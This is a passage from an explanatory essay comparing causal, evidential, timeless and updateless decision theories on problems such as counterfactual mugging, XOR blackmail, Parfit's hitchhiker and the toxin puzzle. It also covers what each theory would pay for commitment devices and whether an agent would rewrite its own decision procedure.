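        if forecast(S, "heads") == "pay":
            balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
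```

The predictor asks for money on heads in Dai's program but on tails in the usual telling, so "the agent's output on heads" can refer to the losing side of the coin in one source and the winning side in another. The labels don't affect the result. An agent that returns "pay" ends with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, and one that refuses ends with $100 either way. The difference is again $4,950.

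### Is it rational to pay after losing?

The case for refusing to pay is that the agent knows it has lost the coin toss and will never be rewarded for paying. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, describes standard decision theory as privileging the agent's perspective at the time of decision. From that perspective, the agent knows that the situation in which it could receive the $10,000 isn't real. A UDT agent instead evaluates its choice from an earlier perspective, and needs some reason to think that this perspective should determine what it does with the money it has now.

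Another objection accepts that the agent should judge policies by what it believed before the predictor spoke, but disputes the expected value of paying. Suppose the agent originally thought it just as likely to meet a second predictor, who tosses a coin and, on one side, takes $10,000 from anyone who would have paid the first predictor. A policy of paying then gains $4,950 on average if the agent meets the first predictor and loses $5,000 on average if it meets the second, so refusing is slightly better. The story gives no reason to think the second predictor exists, but it also leaves the agent's original beliefs unspecified. The objection shows that a UDT agent's answer depends on its prior, without showing that the agent should refuse. Specifying that prior is already one of the theory's hardest problems.

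*Embedded Agency* gives a less exotic argument for paying, using a card game that it treats as equivalent. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it brings p down to zero and saves her money. But if she would show a low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever her card is high. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, p stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time.

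When Alice draws a low card, keeping quiet costs her 25 cents but benefits the Alice who might have drawn a high one. Bob only has to understand how she plays. *Embedded Agency* suggests that something like UDT may lie behind people's ability to keep secrets of this kind. It adds that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. Alice can foresee both cards, but few agents could have foreseen every offer a stranger with a coin might make. Replacing the coin in the mugging with an unknown mathematical fact raises the further problem of what the earlier self is allowed to know.

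### XOR blackmail

EDT agents have their own problem when they receive true messages. One example is *XOR blackmail*, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. The name refers to the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. An agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $10,000. A predictor known to be honest finds out whether the house has termites and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 after receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter if the house has termites or the agent would pay, but not both. The agent receives the letter, which explains this rule.

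An EDT agent that receives the letter reasons that if it pays, the house has no termites, and if it refuses, the house has them.

- Pay: −$100
- Refuse: −$10,000

So it pays. But sending money doesn't kill termites. Assume for simplicity that the predictor never errs, and consider 1,000 houses, of which 10 are infested. If the owners are all agents who would pay, the 990 without termites receive the letter and send $100 each. The other 10 hear nothing and have to pay for repairs. If the owners would all refuse, only the 10 with termites receive the letter, and nobody sends anything. The average costs are

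- Paying policy: 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199
- Refusing policy: 0.01 × $10,000 = $100

The number of infested houses is the same in both groups. The paying policy changes only who receives a letter, and it costs an extra $99 per house, so a UDT agent refuses. A CDT agent also refuses, because paying can't affect the termites and costs it $100 more whatever probability it gives to an infestation.

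Yudkowsky and Soares point out that neither the tickle defense nor ratifiability helps an EDT agent here. The connection between paying and termites comes from the letter, which the agent knows to be true, and not from the agent's desires. Even an agent that understands itself perfectly and expects to pay would treat refusing as strong evidence of termites. The exception is an agent that assigns zero probability to paying, since it can't condition on paying and so never considers it. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory isn't much use if it works only after someone else has identified the right act and convinced the agent that it will choose that act.

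A defender of EDT could point out that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $100 and those who refuse lose $10,000. This is the same argument from results that favored one-boxing, applied only to people who got the letter. Anyone who judges theories by average winnings must therefore say whose winnings to average. One-boxing with transparent boxes and refusing the blackmailer look best only if the average includes people who never saw a full box or a letter. An EDT agent that chose its policy without conditioning on the letter would refuse, because being someone who refuses is not evidence of termites.

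### Does a TDT agent pay the driver?

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky lists the hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves. He explains in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that the agent, already in the city, pays because it calculates that if it had decided not to, the driver would have left it in the desert.

The TDT formula doesn't obviously give this result. With s for "I am in the city", it uses P(o | s, do(C(s) = a)). If this is an ordinary conditional probability, the agent first supposes that its computation returns "refuse" and then considers only the cases in which it is in the city. Such cases are rare, because the driver must have misjudged the agent, but in all of them the agent is safe and keeps its $1,000, so it refuses. This holds even if the driver errs only once in a trillion rides. If the driver never errs, no such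 cases exist, and the conditional probability is undefined.

Yudkowsky's explanation includes an extra instruction. If the agent already knows some of the consequences of its output, it must work out again what they would have been with a different output. This makes the calculation a *counterfactual* in Pearl's technical sense, which has three steps:

1. Use the observations to revise beliefs about background factors, such as whether the driver's judgment was working properly.
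2. Set the output by surgery.
3. Recompute everything downstream of the output, even things the agent has already seen.

Being in the city depends on the agent's output, so it changes in the third step, and refusing leads to being left in the desert. The result of a coin toss is a background factor, so it stays as the agent observed it. An agent that calculates this way pays the driver and refuses the mugger. Some people on the forum doubted that any theory could do both, because in each case the agent loses money in the situation it is in and benefits only in a different one. Separating what depends on the output from what doesn't shows that the combination is at least coherent.

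The three-step method has an odd weakness, though, in that its recommendation can depend on how likely the agent already thought it was to pay. Suppose the driver's mistakes come from a hidden flaw that reverses the judgment 1% of the time. If the agent thought it equally likely to pay or refuse, then on finding itself in the city it remains 99% confident that the flaw was absent. Paying is then worth −$10,990 and refusing −$990,000. But an agent that is certain it will refuse can explain its rescue only by the flaw. Given the flaw, a refuser gets the ride and a payer doesn't, so the agent refuses, as it expected. The method recommends paying only if the agent initially gave itself more than about a 1% chance of doing so.

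The forum post on operationalizing FDT, which tried to define logical connections through shared proofs, avoids this by having the agent forget such observations altogether. The post starts from the fact that ordinary causal surgery doesn't have to deal with them. Whatever an act physically causes lies in the future, so the agent can't have observed it yet. An output with logical consequences can affect things the agent has already seen, and the theory needs a rule for them. Combining this with the choice between intervening and conditioning gives four options:

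| | Keep observations downstream of the output | Forget them |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows into the output | Option 1: refuses | Option 2: pays |
| Leave those arrows in place | Option 3 (EDT): refuses | Option 4: pays |

An agent following option 1 or 3 pays the driver only if it has some separate commitment to earlier plans. The post leaves open the choice between options 2 and 4, on which people with causal intuitions disagree with people with evidential ones. TDT uses interventions, so the relevant choice for it is between options 1 and 2.

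MacDermott and colleagues consider a theory close to TDT, which they call *updateful FDT*, that corresponds to option 1. In their comparison, it takes both boxes when the boxes are transparent. They also write that it intuitively disagrees with EDT about XOR blackmail, which would mean refusing to pay. Taken literally, however, their formula agrees with EDT. If the agent supposes that it outputs "pay" and then conditions on the letter, it infers that the house has no termites, so it pays. To refuse, it has to form its beliefs about the termites first and keep them fixed while it varies its output. The order of the steps therefore matters for the blackmail as well as for the ride.

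Daniel Hintze compared CDT, EDT, TDT and UDT in 2014, judging each by the utility an agent could expect before entering a problem. Hintze counted one procedure as dominating another if it does well wherever the other does and also succeeds on problems where the other fails. On this measure, TDT dominates both CDT and EDT, and UDT dominates TDT. Hintze's formula for TDT uses the probability, given what the agent has seen, that an outcome *would* follow from a given output. This fits Yudkowsky's calculation if the "would" extends to things the agent has already observed. Counterfactual mugging is enough to establish UDT's advantage over TDT, even without the hitchhiker.

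Yudkowsky clearly intended a TDT agent to pay, and the three-step calculation is a reasonable way to make that intention precise. But his intention doesn't define how TDT should reach that answer. The abstract of his 2010 paper gives TDT's answers to Newcomb's problem, a relative of the gum problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and in none of these has the agent seen something that depends on its own output.

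### The answers so far

In the table, predictors run or model the agent's computation unless noted otherwise, and UDT agents intervene on their output. FDT's answers match the UDT 1.0 column when it chooses actions and the UDT 1.1 column when it chooses policies. A dagger marks an answer that is disputed or depends on how one fills a gap in the theory. Most daggers in the EDT column come from the tickle defense, those in the CDT column come from disagreement about unstable choices, and most in the TDT column come from the question of which observations to keep.

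| Problem | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT 1.0 | UDT 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box† | One box | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, predictor detects a hidden trait | Both boxes | One box† | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Numbered copies, $10 each for differing | May match | May match | May match† | May match† | Differ |
| $10 or $20, if a simulated counterpart agrees | May ask for $10 | May ask for $10 | May ask for $10 | May ask for $10 | $20 |
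| Chewing gum | Chew | Avoid† | Chew | Chew | Chew |
| Newcomb's Soda | Vanilla | Chocolate† | Vanilla | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma, choices match 80% of the time | Confess | Stay silent | Depends on why they match | Depends on why they match | Depends on why they match |
| Death in Damascus, with a costly horse | No stable choice† | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
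| Red, green and transparent boxes | Wavers between red and green† | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Ahmed's bet on the past and the laws | Raise arm | Keep arm down | Keep arm down† | Keep arm down† | Keep arm down† |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay† | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box† | One box | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging, after losing | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
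| XOR blackmail, letter received | Refuse | Pay | Refuse† | Refuse | Refuse |

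## What each theory would pay to bind itself in advance

In several of these problems, an agent does something it would earlier have paid to prevent. The amount it would have paid measures how far its later choice departs from its earlier wishes, and we can calculate that amount the same way for every theory.

### How to price a commitment

Suppose someone offers the agent a device that irrevocably fixes its later choice, before the predictor has made a forecast or tossed a coin. To find the most the agent would pay:

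1. Use its theory to work out what it will do later without the device, given what it will then have observed.
2. Calculate the expected utility of going ahead without the device, using the same theory and the agent's beliefs at the time of the offer. (A UDT agent uses its prior.)
3. Do the same for each policy that the device could fix, and take the highest result.
4. Subtract the expected utility without the device from the highest expected utility with it.

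Utility is proportional to dollars, so the difference is a price. The method assumes that the agent can foresee its own choices and that the predictor is equally accurate about agents with and without the device.

A CDT agent that learns of Newcomb's problem before the predictor examines it would pay up to $979,000 for a device that binds it to taking one box. Without the device it will take both boxes, so it values the game at $11,000, and binding itself before the forecast raises that value to $990,000. Once the predictor has made its forecast, the device is worth nothing to a CDT agent, and an agent already bound by it would pay up to $1,000 to escape. A device with an escape clause would not help, because a good predictor would foresee the escape.

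Before Newcomb's Soda, an EDT agent would pay up to $1,000 to bind itself to choosing vanilla ice cream. Without the device it will choose chocolate, and it has an even chance of getting the chocolate soda, so it expects $500,000. As Yudkowsky points out, a commitment made before the drink is no evidence about which soda the researchers will assign, so binding itself to vanilla leaves the chance of the million at one half and adds $1,000. This price assumes that the agent will later apply the 90% figure to itself, although it can already foresee choosing chocolate whichever soda it drinks. Before XOR blackmail, an EDT agent would pay up to $99, the difference between the average costs of the paying policy and the refusing policy.

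CDT, EDT and TDT agents all refuse to pay after losing the toss in counterfactual mugging. Before the toss, each values a meeting with a perfect predictor at nothing without the device and at $4,950 with it. If the predictor is right with probability r, the price is

(5,000r − 50) − (5,000 − 5,000r) = 10,000r − 5,050,

or $4,850 when r is 0.99.

The table gives the most each agent would pay to bind itself in advance. The predictor is perfect in counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail, and right 99% of the time in the other problems with a predictor. A dagger marks a price that depends on a disputed answer.

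| Problem, with the device offered in time | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT 1.0 | UDT 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $979,000 | $0† | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Transparent boxes | $979,010 | $979,010 | $0† | $0 | $0 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $979,010 | $979,010 | $0† | $0 | $0 |
| Newcomb's Soda | $0 | $1,000† | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| XOR blackmail | $0 | $99 | $0† | $0 | $0 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | $4,950 | $4,950 | $0 | $0 |
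| Numbered copies, per copy | Up to $10 | Up to $10 | Up to $10† | Up to $10† | $0 |

The extra $10 with transparent boxes comes from the 1% of cases where the second box is empty and the agent can still take the $1,000.

### Why some prices are zero

Most of the zeros occur because the agent will do the same thing without the device. CDT agents already eat vanilla and refuse the blackmailer, and EDT agents already take one box. (If the tickle defense leads an EDT agent to take both boxes, its price is the same as a CDT agent's.) TDT agents do all of these things. If they recalculate what they have seen, as Yudkowsky intended, they also pay the driver and take one transparent box. A TDT agent that kept its observations fixed would have the same prices as an EDT agent for the hitchhiker, the transparent boxes and the blackmail.

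UDT 1.1's zeros also have a more general explanation. The agent already follows the policy f* with the highest expected utility under its prior, and the device can only replace f* with another policy f. Since EU(f) is never higher than EU(f*), the device can't be worth anything to the agent. UDT 1.0 has no such guarantee, as the example of the numbered copies shows.

The argument assumes that only the agent's policy matters. If other people can see a commitment device but can't read the agent's policy, even a UDT 1.1 agent might pay for the device to convince them of what it was going to do anyway. An agent that would pay nothing may also still do badly. A CDT agent that first hears about Newcomb's problem after the prediction will pay nothing for a device and usually leave with only $1,000.

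A binding device can also be valuable when nobody makes a prediction. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) discusses a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its fraction of the apple to her, but if she accepts infinitely many she must leave Eden, a loss of 10. No single piece changes whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so accepting each one looks better under both CDT and EDT. She accepts every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would end up with almost 1, so she would pay nearly 10 for the device.

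Meacham also describes a case from Arntzenius in which an EDT agent would pay to stop itself from using true information. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. Whether it hears that it will win or lose, the EDT agent prefers the Red Sox, because that bet wins more and loses less. It expects to lose $7 over the series, whereas a CDT agent ignores the message, bets on the Yankees and expects to win $7. Before the series, the EDT agent would pay up to $14 to bind itself to betting on the Yankees.

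### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists and philosophers studied conflicts between earlier and later choices long before anyone proposed TDT or UDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly, even though each choice seems to serve them well.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the *Allais paradox*, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both preferences. If u is the utility of an amount and u(0) is 0, the first preference means that

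u(2,400) > (33/34) × u(2,500).

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives 0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500), which contradicts the second preference.

Now suppose that someone rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, a switch determines the prize at 12:05. Setting Y pays $2,400, and setting X gives a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Before noon, an agent with these preferences wants the switch at X, but if the game continues after noon it wants Y. The switch starts at Y, and moving it costs a penny. The agent can deal with this conflict in three ways:

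- A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now and doesn't ask whether it will carry it out. It pays a penny to move the switch to X, and if the game continues it pays another to move it back.
- A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its later choices and treats them as facts to plan around. It leaves the switch at Y, or pays for a lock if it can find a cheap one.
- A *resolute* chooser moves the switch to X and leaves it there, because that was its plan.

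The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* mentions that counting regret as part of the outcome can make the preferences consistent. Winning nothing may feel worse to someone who could have had $2,400 for certain. But a person with this motive would presumably feel the same regret after losing with the switch at X, since the certain $2,400 was available at 12:05. They would then have no reason to move the switch in the first place.

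Yudkowsky traces the term *dynamically consistent*, for agents without such reversals, to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, and "sophisticated chooser" to work by Peter Hammond and Menahem Yaari in the 1970s. Ulysses was a sophisticated chooser when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. The pricing method assumes a sophisticated agent, because a naive CDT agent would plan to take one box, expect to keep to the plan and see no need for a commitment device.

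The philosopher Edward McClennen argued for resolute choice in 1985 and later in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He argued that sophisticated choosers tend to do worse than agents who can keep to a plan, because they have to spend resources on restraints such as ropes and locks. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks it is even better to have a decision procedure that gives the same answer at every time, so that the agent doesn't need resolve.

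### A game in which one player needs to commit

One of McClennen's examples has two players, Row and Column. Row chooses between D and No-D. Column sees Row's choice, then chooses between U and No-U. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column: No-U | Column: U |
|---|---|---|
| Row: No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row: D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better with U whatever Row has done, getting 4 instead of 3 if Row played No-D and 2 instead of 1 if Row played D. Row can foresee this and plays D to get 2 instead of 1, so each player ends up with 2. Both would prefer No-D followed by No-U, which gives Row 4 and Column 3.

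Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, Row has no dominant option here. Row would play No-D if Column were going to play No-U, so McClennen blames the bad result on Column's habit of maximising at the last step. Column can fix this with a device that rules out U. The device has a cost, which Yudkowsky illustrates by reducing Column's payoff from 3 to 2.8. By the pricing method, Column should be willing to pay up to 1, so a device that costs 0.2 is well worth buying. If Row can tell that Column is resolute, Column gets the full 3 without a device.

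That condition matters because if Column resolves to play No-U and Row doesn't find out, Row plays D and Column gets 1, its worst result. Yudkowsky suggests that Column should instead resolve to play No-U only if Row plays No-D. This protects Column and gives Row a stronger reason to cooperate. Row then gets 4 for No-D and 2 for D, but would get 3 for D if Column played No-U unconditionally.

The game has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with Row as the driver and Column as the passenger who must decide whether to pay. If Row can work out what Column's decision computation would return after No-D, a UDT agent playing Column chooses No-U and gets 3 without a device.

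### How resolute choice differs from updatelessness

A resolute CDT agent that hears about Newcomb's problem in advance will resolve to take one box and then do so, as a UDT agent does. But a resolute chooser can only keep a plan it has actually made. Greene points out that in the usual version, the agent first hears about the game when it sees the boxes, so a resolute chooser has no plan to keep and takes both. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor explains the rules only after the agent has lost. A UDT agent pays anyway, even if it has never considered the question. McClennen allowed in a footnote that a plan the agent *would* have made might also count, but according to Greene, McClennen didn't develop the idea.

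Resolute choice and UDT can also differ when there is a plan, because a resolute chooser plans using everything it knows at the time. Suppose an agent sees a coin land tails on Monday and learns on Tuesday that the toss was part of a counterfactual mugging, which it has lost. If it plans on Tuesday for meeting the predictor on Wednesday, a resolute CDT agent will plan to refuse and then refuse. A UDT agent will pay, since it ignores Monday's observation when it compares policies.

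### Does paying for a device count against a theory?

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne thought that Eve reasons correctly but lacks the useful ability to bind herself. Meacham calls the general idea the *Binding Principle*: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory.

This principle would also excuse CDT in Reed Richter's longer version of Death in Damascus. The man starts halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour from either, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still outside a city. If he follows CDT, he soon turns back from whichever city he sets out for, so he wanders for four hours, tired and thirsty, and then hurries to the nearer one. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and go straight there.

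Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because adding a binding device creates a different problem with more options, and success in that problem doesn't justify a choice in the original one. Greene similarly argues that a hitchhiker who could charm any driver into giving them a lift would do well under CDT, but that this doesn't show that CDT agents fail in the desert because they lack charm. For Greene, the driver responds only to whether the agent will pay. A CDT agent would get a lift if it had a rational motive to pay, such as expecting to feel terrible if it didn't.

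These objections seem right to me as far as they go. They don't yet show that CDT's answers are mistaken, since a two-boxer doesn't need the Binding Principle to deny that low winnings are a sign of irrationality. Yudkowsky proposes a more precise test for when the need for a device shows a fault in a theory. A problem is *time-invariant* if an agent that performs a given act at a given time gets the same outcome whenever it made the decision, leaving aside the cost of committing. His argument runs as follows:

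1. If an agent needs a device or a special resolution in a time-invariant problem, it is dynamically inconsistent.
2. Newcomb's problem is time-invariant. The predictor is equally good at forecasting agents who committed themselves in advance and agents who decide on the spot, so both kinds of one-boxer usually find the million.
3. A CDT agent would pay to commit itself before the prediction.
4. So CDT agents are dynamically inconsistent.

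McClennen's game may not pass this test, because Row might recognise only commitments that Column makes visible. In that case Column pays for something a last-minute decision couldn't provide.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent's preferences have not changed. It prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both before and after the prediction, just as Column always prefers 4 to 3. A commitment made before the prediction causes the agent to take only one box and the predictor to fill it. A decision made afterwards has only the first effect. On this view, the agent is consistent, because it is evaluating two different decisions. Ulysses differs because his preferences will change when he hears the song.

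Yudkowsky answers with Newcomb's Soda, in which an EDT agent would rather commit to vanilla before drinking but chooses chocolate afterwards. Someone who eats vanilla gets the same payoff regardless of when they decided to, so the problem is time-invariant. An evidentialist could reply that the two decisions differ as evidence, since a choice made after drinking is evidence about the soda and a commitment made before is not. Most causal decision theorists would regard this as a poor excuse. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who rejects it should also reject the causal theorist's excuse that early and late decisions have different effects.

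This comparison will convince someone who already thinks outcomes alone should settle the matter. A causal decision theorist thinks effects are a reason to act and news is not, so they can accept one reply and reject the other without being arbitrary. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he hasn't yet justified defining time-invariance by outcomes alone, and he doesn't press the case against CDT further at that point. TDT also fails his test. Counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor is time-invariant, yet a TDT agent would pay $4,950 for a device that binds it in advance.

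Before the prediction and before the drink, CDT and EDT both recommend committing to one box and to vanilla. When the time comes to choose, CDT takes both boxes and EDT picks chocolate. This offers an answer to Nozick's question about how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the chewing gum. Even by CDT's own standards, there is a reason to commit in advance to taking one box, but no reason to commit to avoiding gum.

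### The toxin puzzle

A device guarantees the later act, but often people can only decide in advance what they will do. The LessWrong entry *Pre-commitment* also calls this pre-commitment. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about whether such a decision is always possible. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scan detects the intention, and the money arrives in the morning. The person doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, but they can't use devices or side bets to make themselves drink it.

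By the afternoon, drinking the toxin can only make a person ill. If they can foresee at midnight that they will therefore refuse, it is hard to see how they can sincerely intend to drink it. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy takes the puzzle to suggest that people can't intend an act they will prefer not to perform, even when they have a strong self-interested reason to intend it.

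The "rationalist solution" holds that they can, because drinking is rational if forming the intention was. Levy rejects two arguments for this. The first treats the intention as a promise to oneself, but Levy denies that forming an intention amounts to making a promise. The second, from the philosopher David Gauthier, appeals to rational self-interest.

A UDT agent's choice depends on what the scan detects. If the scan in effect predicts what the agent's decision computation will return the next afternoon, the puzzle resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, and the agent drinks. It can easily form the intention because it expects to choose to drink when the time comes. But if the scan detects some state that the agent could be in at midnight without going on to drink, the agent would want to be in that state and then not drink. Kavka's puzzle is difficult because a sincere intention to drink doesn't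 seem to be such a state for people who know their own minds.

Resolute choosers have a harder time, because they must drink in the afternoon even though a fresh calculation will then favor not drinking. To adopt the plan sincerely at midnight, they have to be confident that they will override that calculation. McClennen must therefore either assume that they have an unusual psychological ability or argue that the earlier plan changes what it is rational to do.

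### Which earlier plan should count?

Gauthier tries to supply such an argument. In Greene's general statement of the proposal, an agent should perform an act if, at some earlier time, following a plan that includes the act maximises expected utility. By this rule, the hitchhiker should pay if we evaluate the plan before the driver makes a judgment. But after the rescue, the best plan is to refuse, and the proposal doesn't specify which time to use.

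We can't fix this by accepting any earlier time, as Greene shows with an example containing two predictors. An agent will have the chance to accept or refuse $1,000. Long before that, a psychologist gives it $1 billion if she predicts that it will accept. Later, another psychologist gives it $1 million if he predicts that it will refuse. Each is right 90% of the time. Before either prediction, the two plans are worth

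- Accept: 0.9 × $1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $900,101,000
- Refuse: 0.1 × $1,000,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $100,900,000

Between the predictions, the agent can no longer influence the billion. On a causal calculation, the rest of the game is worth $101,000 if the agent accepts and $900,000 if it refuses, so the best plan changes from accepting to refusing. After the second prediction, it changes back to accepting.

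Between the predictions, a CDT agent would pay up to $799,000 for a device that makes it refuse. If it knew at the start that someone would offer it this device, it would pay about $799 million to make sure it couldn't buy one. An agent can therefore lose a lot of money by binding itself as soon as doing so seems attractive.

Greene concludes that agents should evaluate plans from the beginning, either of the agent's life or of everything, using causal expected utility. Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* also goes back to a starting point, but one defined by beliefs instead of time. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Its value is

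CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic gives the agent's initial probabilities and iu its initial utilities. The colon stands for either a causal or an evidential supposition. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present problem.

Meacham's proposal is very close to UDT 1.1. The agent chooses a policy without updating, and needs neither willpower nor an earlier plan. It can still respond to evidence, because its strategy may recommend different acts for different current beliefs. The main difference is that Meacham's formula doesn't use logical suppositions about the output of a computation. For agents who don't know their initial probabilities, Meacham also gives a version that averages over the possible initial probabilities and uses the agent's current utilities.

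Some people have asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial beliefs instead of its current ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" just means recommended by standard decision theory, the question assumes what is in dispute. That is fair, but it doesn't settle which starting beliefs the agent should use. Meacham suggests they might be the agent's *ur-priors*, the probabilities it ought to have with no evidence.

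Greene objects that an agent with no evidence wouldn't know what day it was. Let p be the agent's probability that it is living before the driver's judgment, and suppose the driver is almost perfectly reliable. On a causal calculation, committing to pay helps only if the judgment is still to come. The expected benefit is therefore p × $1,000,000 and the cost is $1,000, so the agent pays only if p is above 0.001. Whether it pays depends on where the judgment falls among all the days the agent might be living in, which seems arbitrary. If the fare were more than $500,000, the agent would refuse even if p were one half.

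This objection is strong against the causal version of Meacham's theory, but a UDT agent can avoid it. The agent supposes that its computation returns "pay", and the driver's judgment depends on that output no matter when the agent decides.

Meacham concedes a problem for cohesive decision theory that is harder to avoid. The theory judges a policy by what would happen if the agent followed it, which is risky for anyone who might not follow it. For example, someone with a drinking problem enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to give in and drink if they go. Their best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. A sophisticated chooser stays at home because they expect to drink.

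### Deciding or carrying out a commitment

Gauthier and Meacham both want the later act to be rational, but Schwarz suggests in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that it needn't be. Few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class Schwarz taught were following EDT, since many would also take just one box if both were transparent. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the predictor had put the million in it.

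Schwarz accepts that an agent who can bind itself before the prediction should do so. But binding turns its future self into something like an automaton, which carries out the plan without considering its options. The agent then takes one box without *deciding* to, so a causal decision theorist can endorse the commitment and still say that it is never rational to decide to take one box.

An agent gets no warning of the standard problem, so it might want to bind itself to one-boxing now, in case it ever meets such a predictor. Schwarz replies with a case he calls *Newcomb's Revenge*, in which a demon fills the closed box only if it predicts that the agent would take *both* boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both of the demon's boxes, but agents who would two-box in the original problem usually find the million in the closed one.

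If the original predictor and the demon are each right 99% of the time, a disposition to one-box in the original problem gains an average of $979,000 with the original predictor and loses an average of $980,000 with the demon. The disposition is therefore worth having only if the original predictor is very slightly more likely to turn up than the demon, and Schwarz sees no reason to think it is.

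One reader replied that ordinary life resembles the original problem far more often, because people often give others trust or power based on whether they expect those others to abuse it, and hardly anyone rewards a disposition to grab the extra money. Schwarz answered that real people also care about their integrity, their reputation and each other, so standard theories may already explain why they behave decently. Either way, a UDT agent can accept the calculation. If its prior made the demon likely enough, it would take both boxes in the original problem too.

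A recent proposal from the online discussion of UDT goes further in separating commitment from decision. It treats updatelessness as part of a theory of commitment, which studies what agents should bind their future selves to do, and keeps CDT or EDT as the theory of rational choice. Under this proposal, agents should make a single general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver after the rescue out of something like loyalty to their past self, and can agree that paying is irrational by ordinary standards.

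This view is attractive because it gives much the same advice as UDT without claiming that it is rational to pay the mugger after losing the toss. It also fits Schwarz's distinction between deciding and carrying out a plan. But it requires that people can make and keep such a commitment, which the toxin puzzle calls into question. On this view, whether they can is an empirical matter, and the evidence offered is that people sometimes get up early because they decided to the night before. But getting up early usually still serves some purpose in the morning, while drinking the toxin serves none in the afternoon.

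A CDT agent would pay a great deal to bind itself before a prediction but nothing once the predictor has made its forecast, so it has reason to make only part of this commitment. The full commitment, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, also covers predictions made before the agent committed. Keeping it in those cases means giving up $1,000 without changing what is in the box. The proposal's answer is that hardly anyone has ever predicted a person closely enough for these cases to matter. That seems true of people today, but the agreement with UDT then depends on who has been making predictions, and when.

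## Whether an agent would rewrite its own decision procedure

A commitment device fixes one later choice, but an agent that can edit its own program could replace the procedure that makes all its choices. Yudkowsky calls a decision procedure *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent using it would rather have a different one, even if the agent can't make the change. For example, a person who thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance and regrets being a two-boxer has a reflectively inconsistent decision procedure.

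Reflective consistency is a stricter requirement than dynamic consistency. A dynamically inconsistent agent wants its later self to choose differently, so it would prefer a procedure that made that different choice, which makes it reflectively inconsistent too. The converse doesn't hold, because someone might pay an agent to *reason* differently, whatever it chose. The stricter requirement helps Yudkowsky's case against CDT. Causal decision theorists can deny that a CDT agent's preferences ever reverse, but they would find it much harder to deny that, before meeting the predictor, the agent would want a different procedure.

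### Why a CDT agent would replace CDT

Suppose a CDT agent expects to play Newcomb's problem and the predictor hasn't examined it yet. It can keep its program, or add an exception that makes it take one box in this problem. Editing the program is a physical act that affects what the predictor will find. As with a binding device, the CDT formula gives $11,000 for leaving the program as it is and $990,000 for adding the exception (with a perfect predictor, as in Yudkowsky's version, the figures are $1,000 and $1,000,000). If the agent has only a chance ε of playing, the exception is worth ε × $979,000, so a one-in-a-million chance justifies spending 97 cents on the edit.

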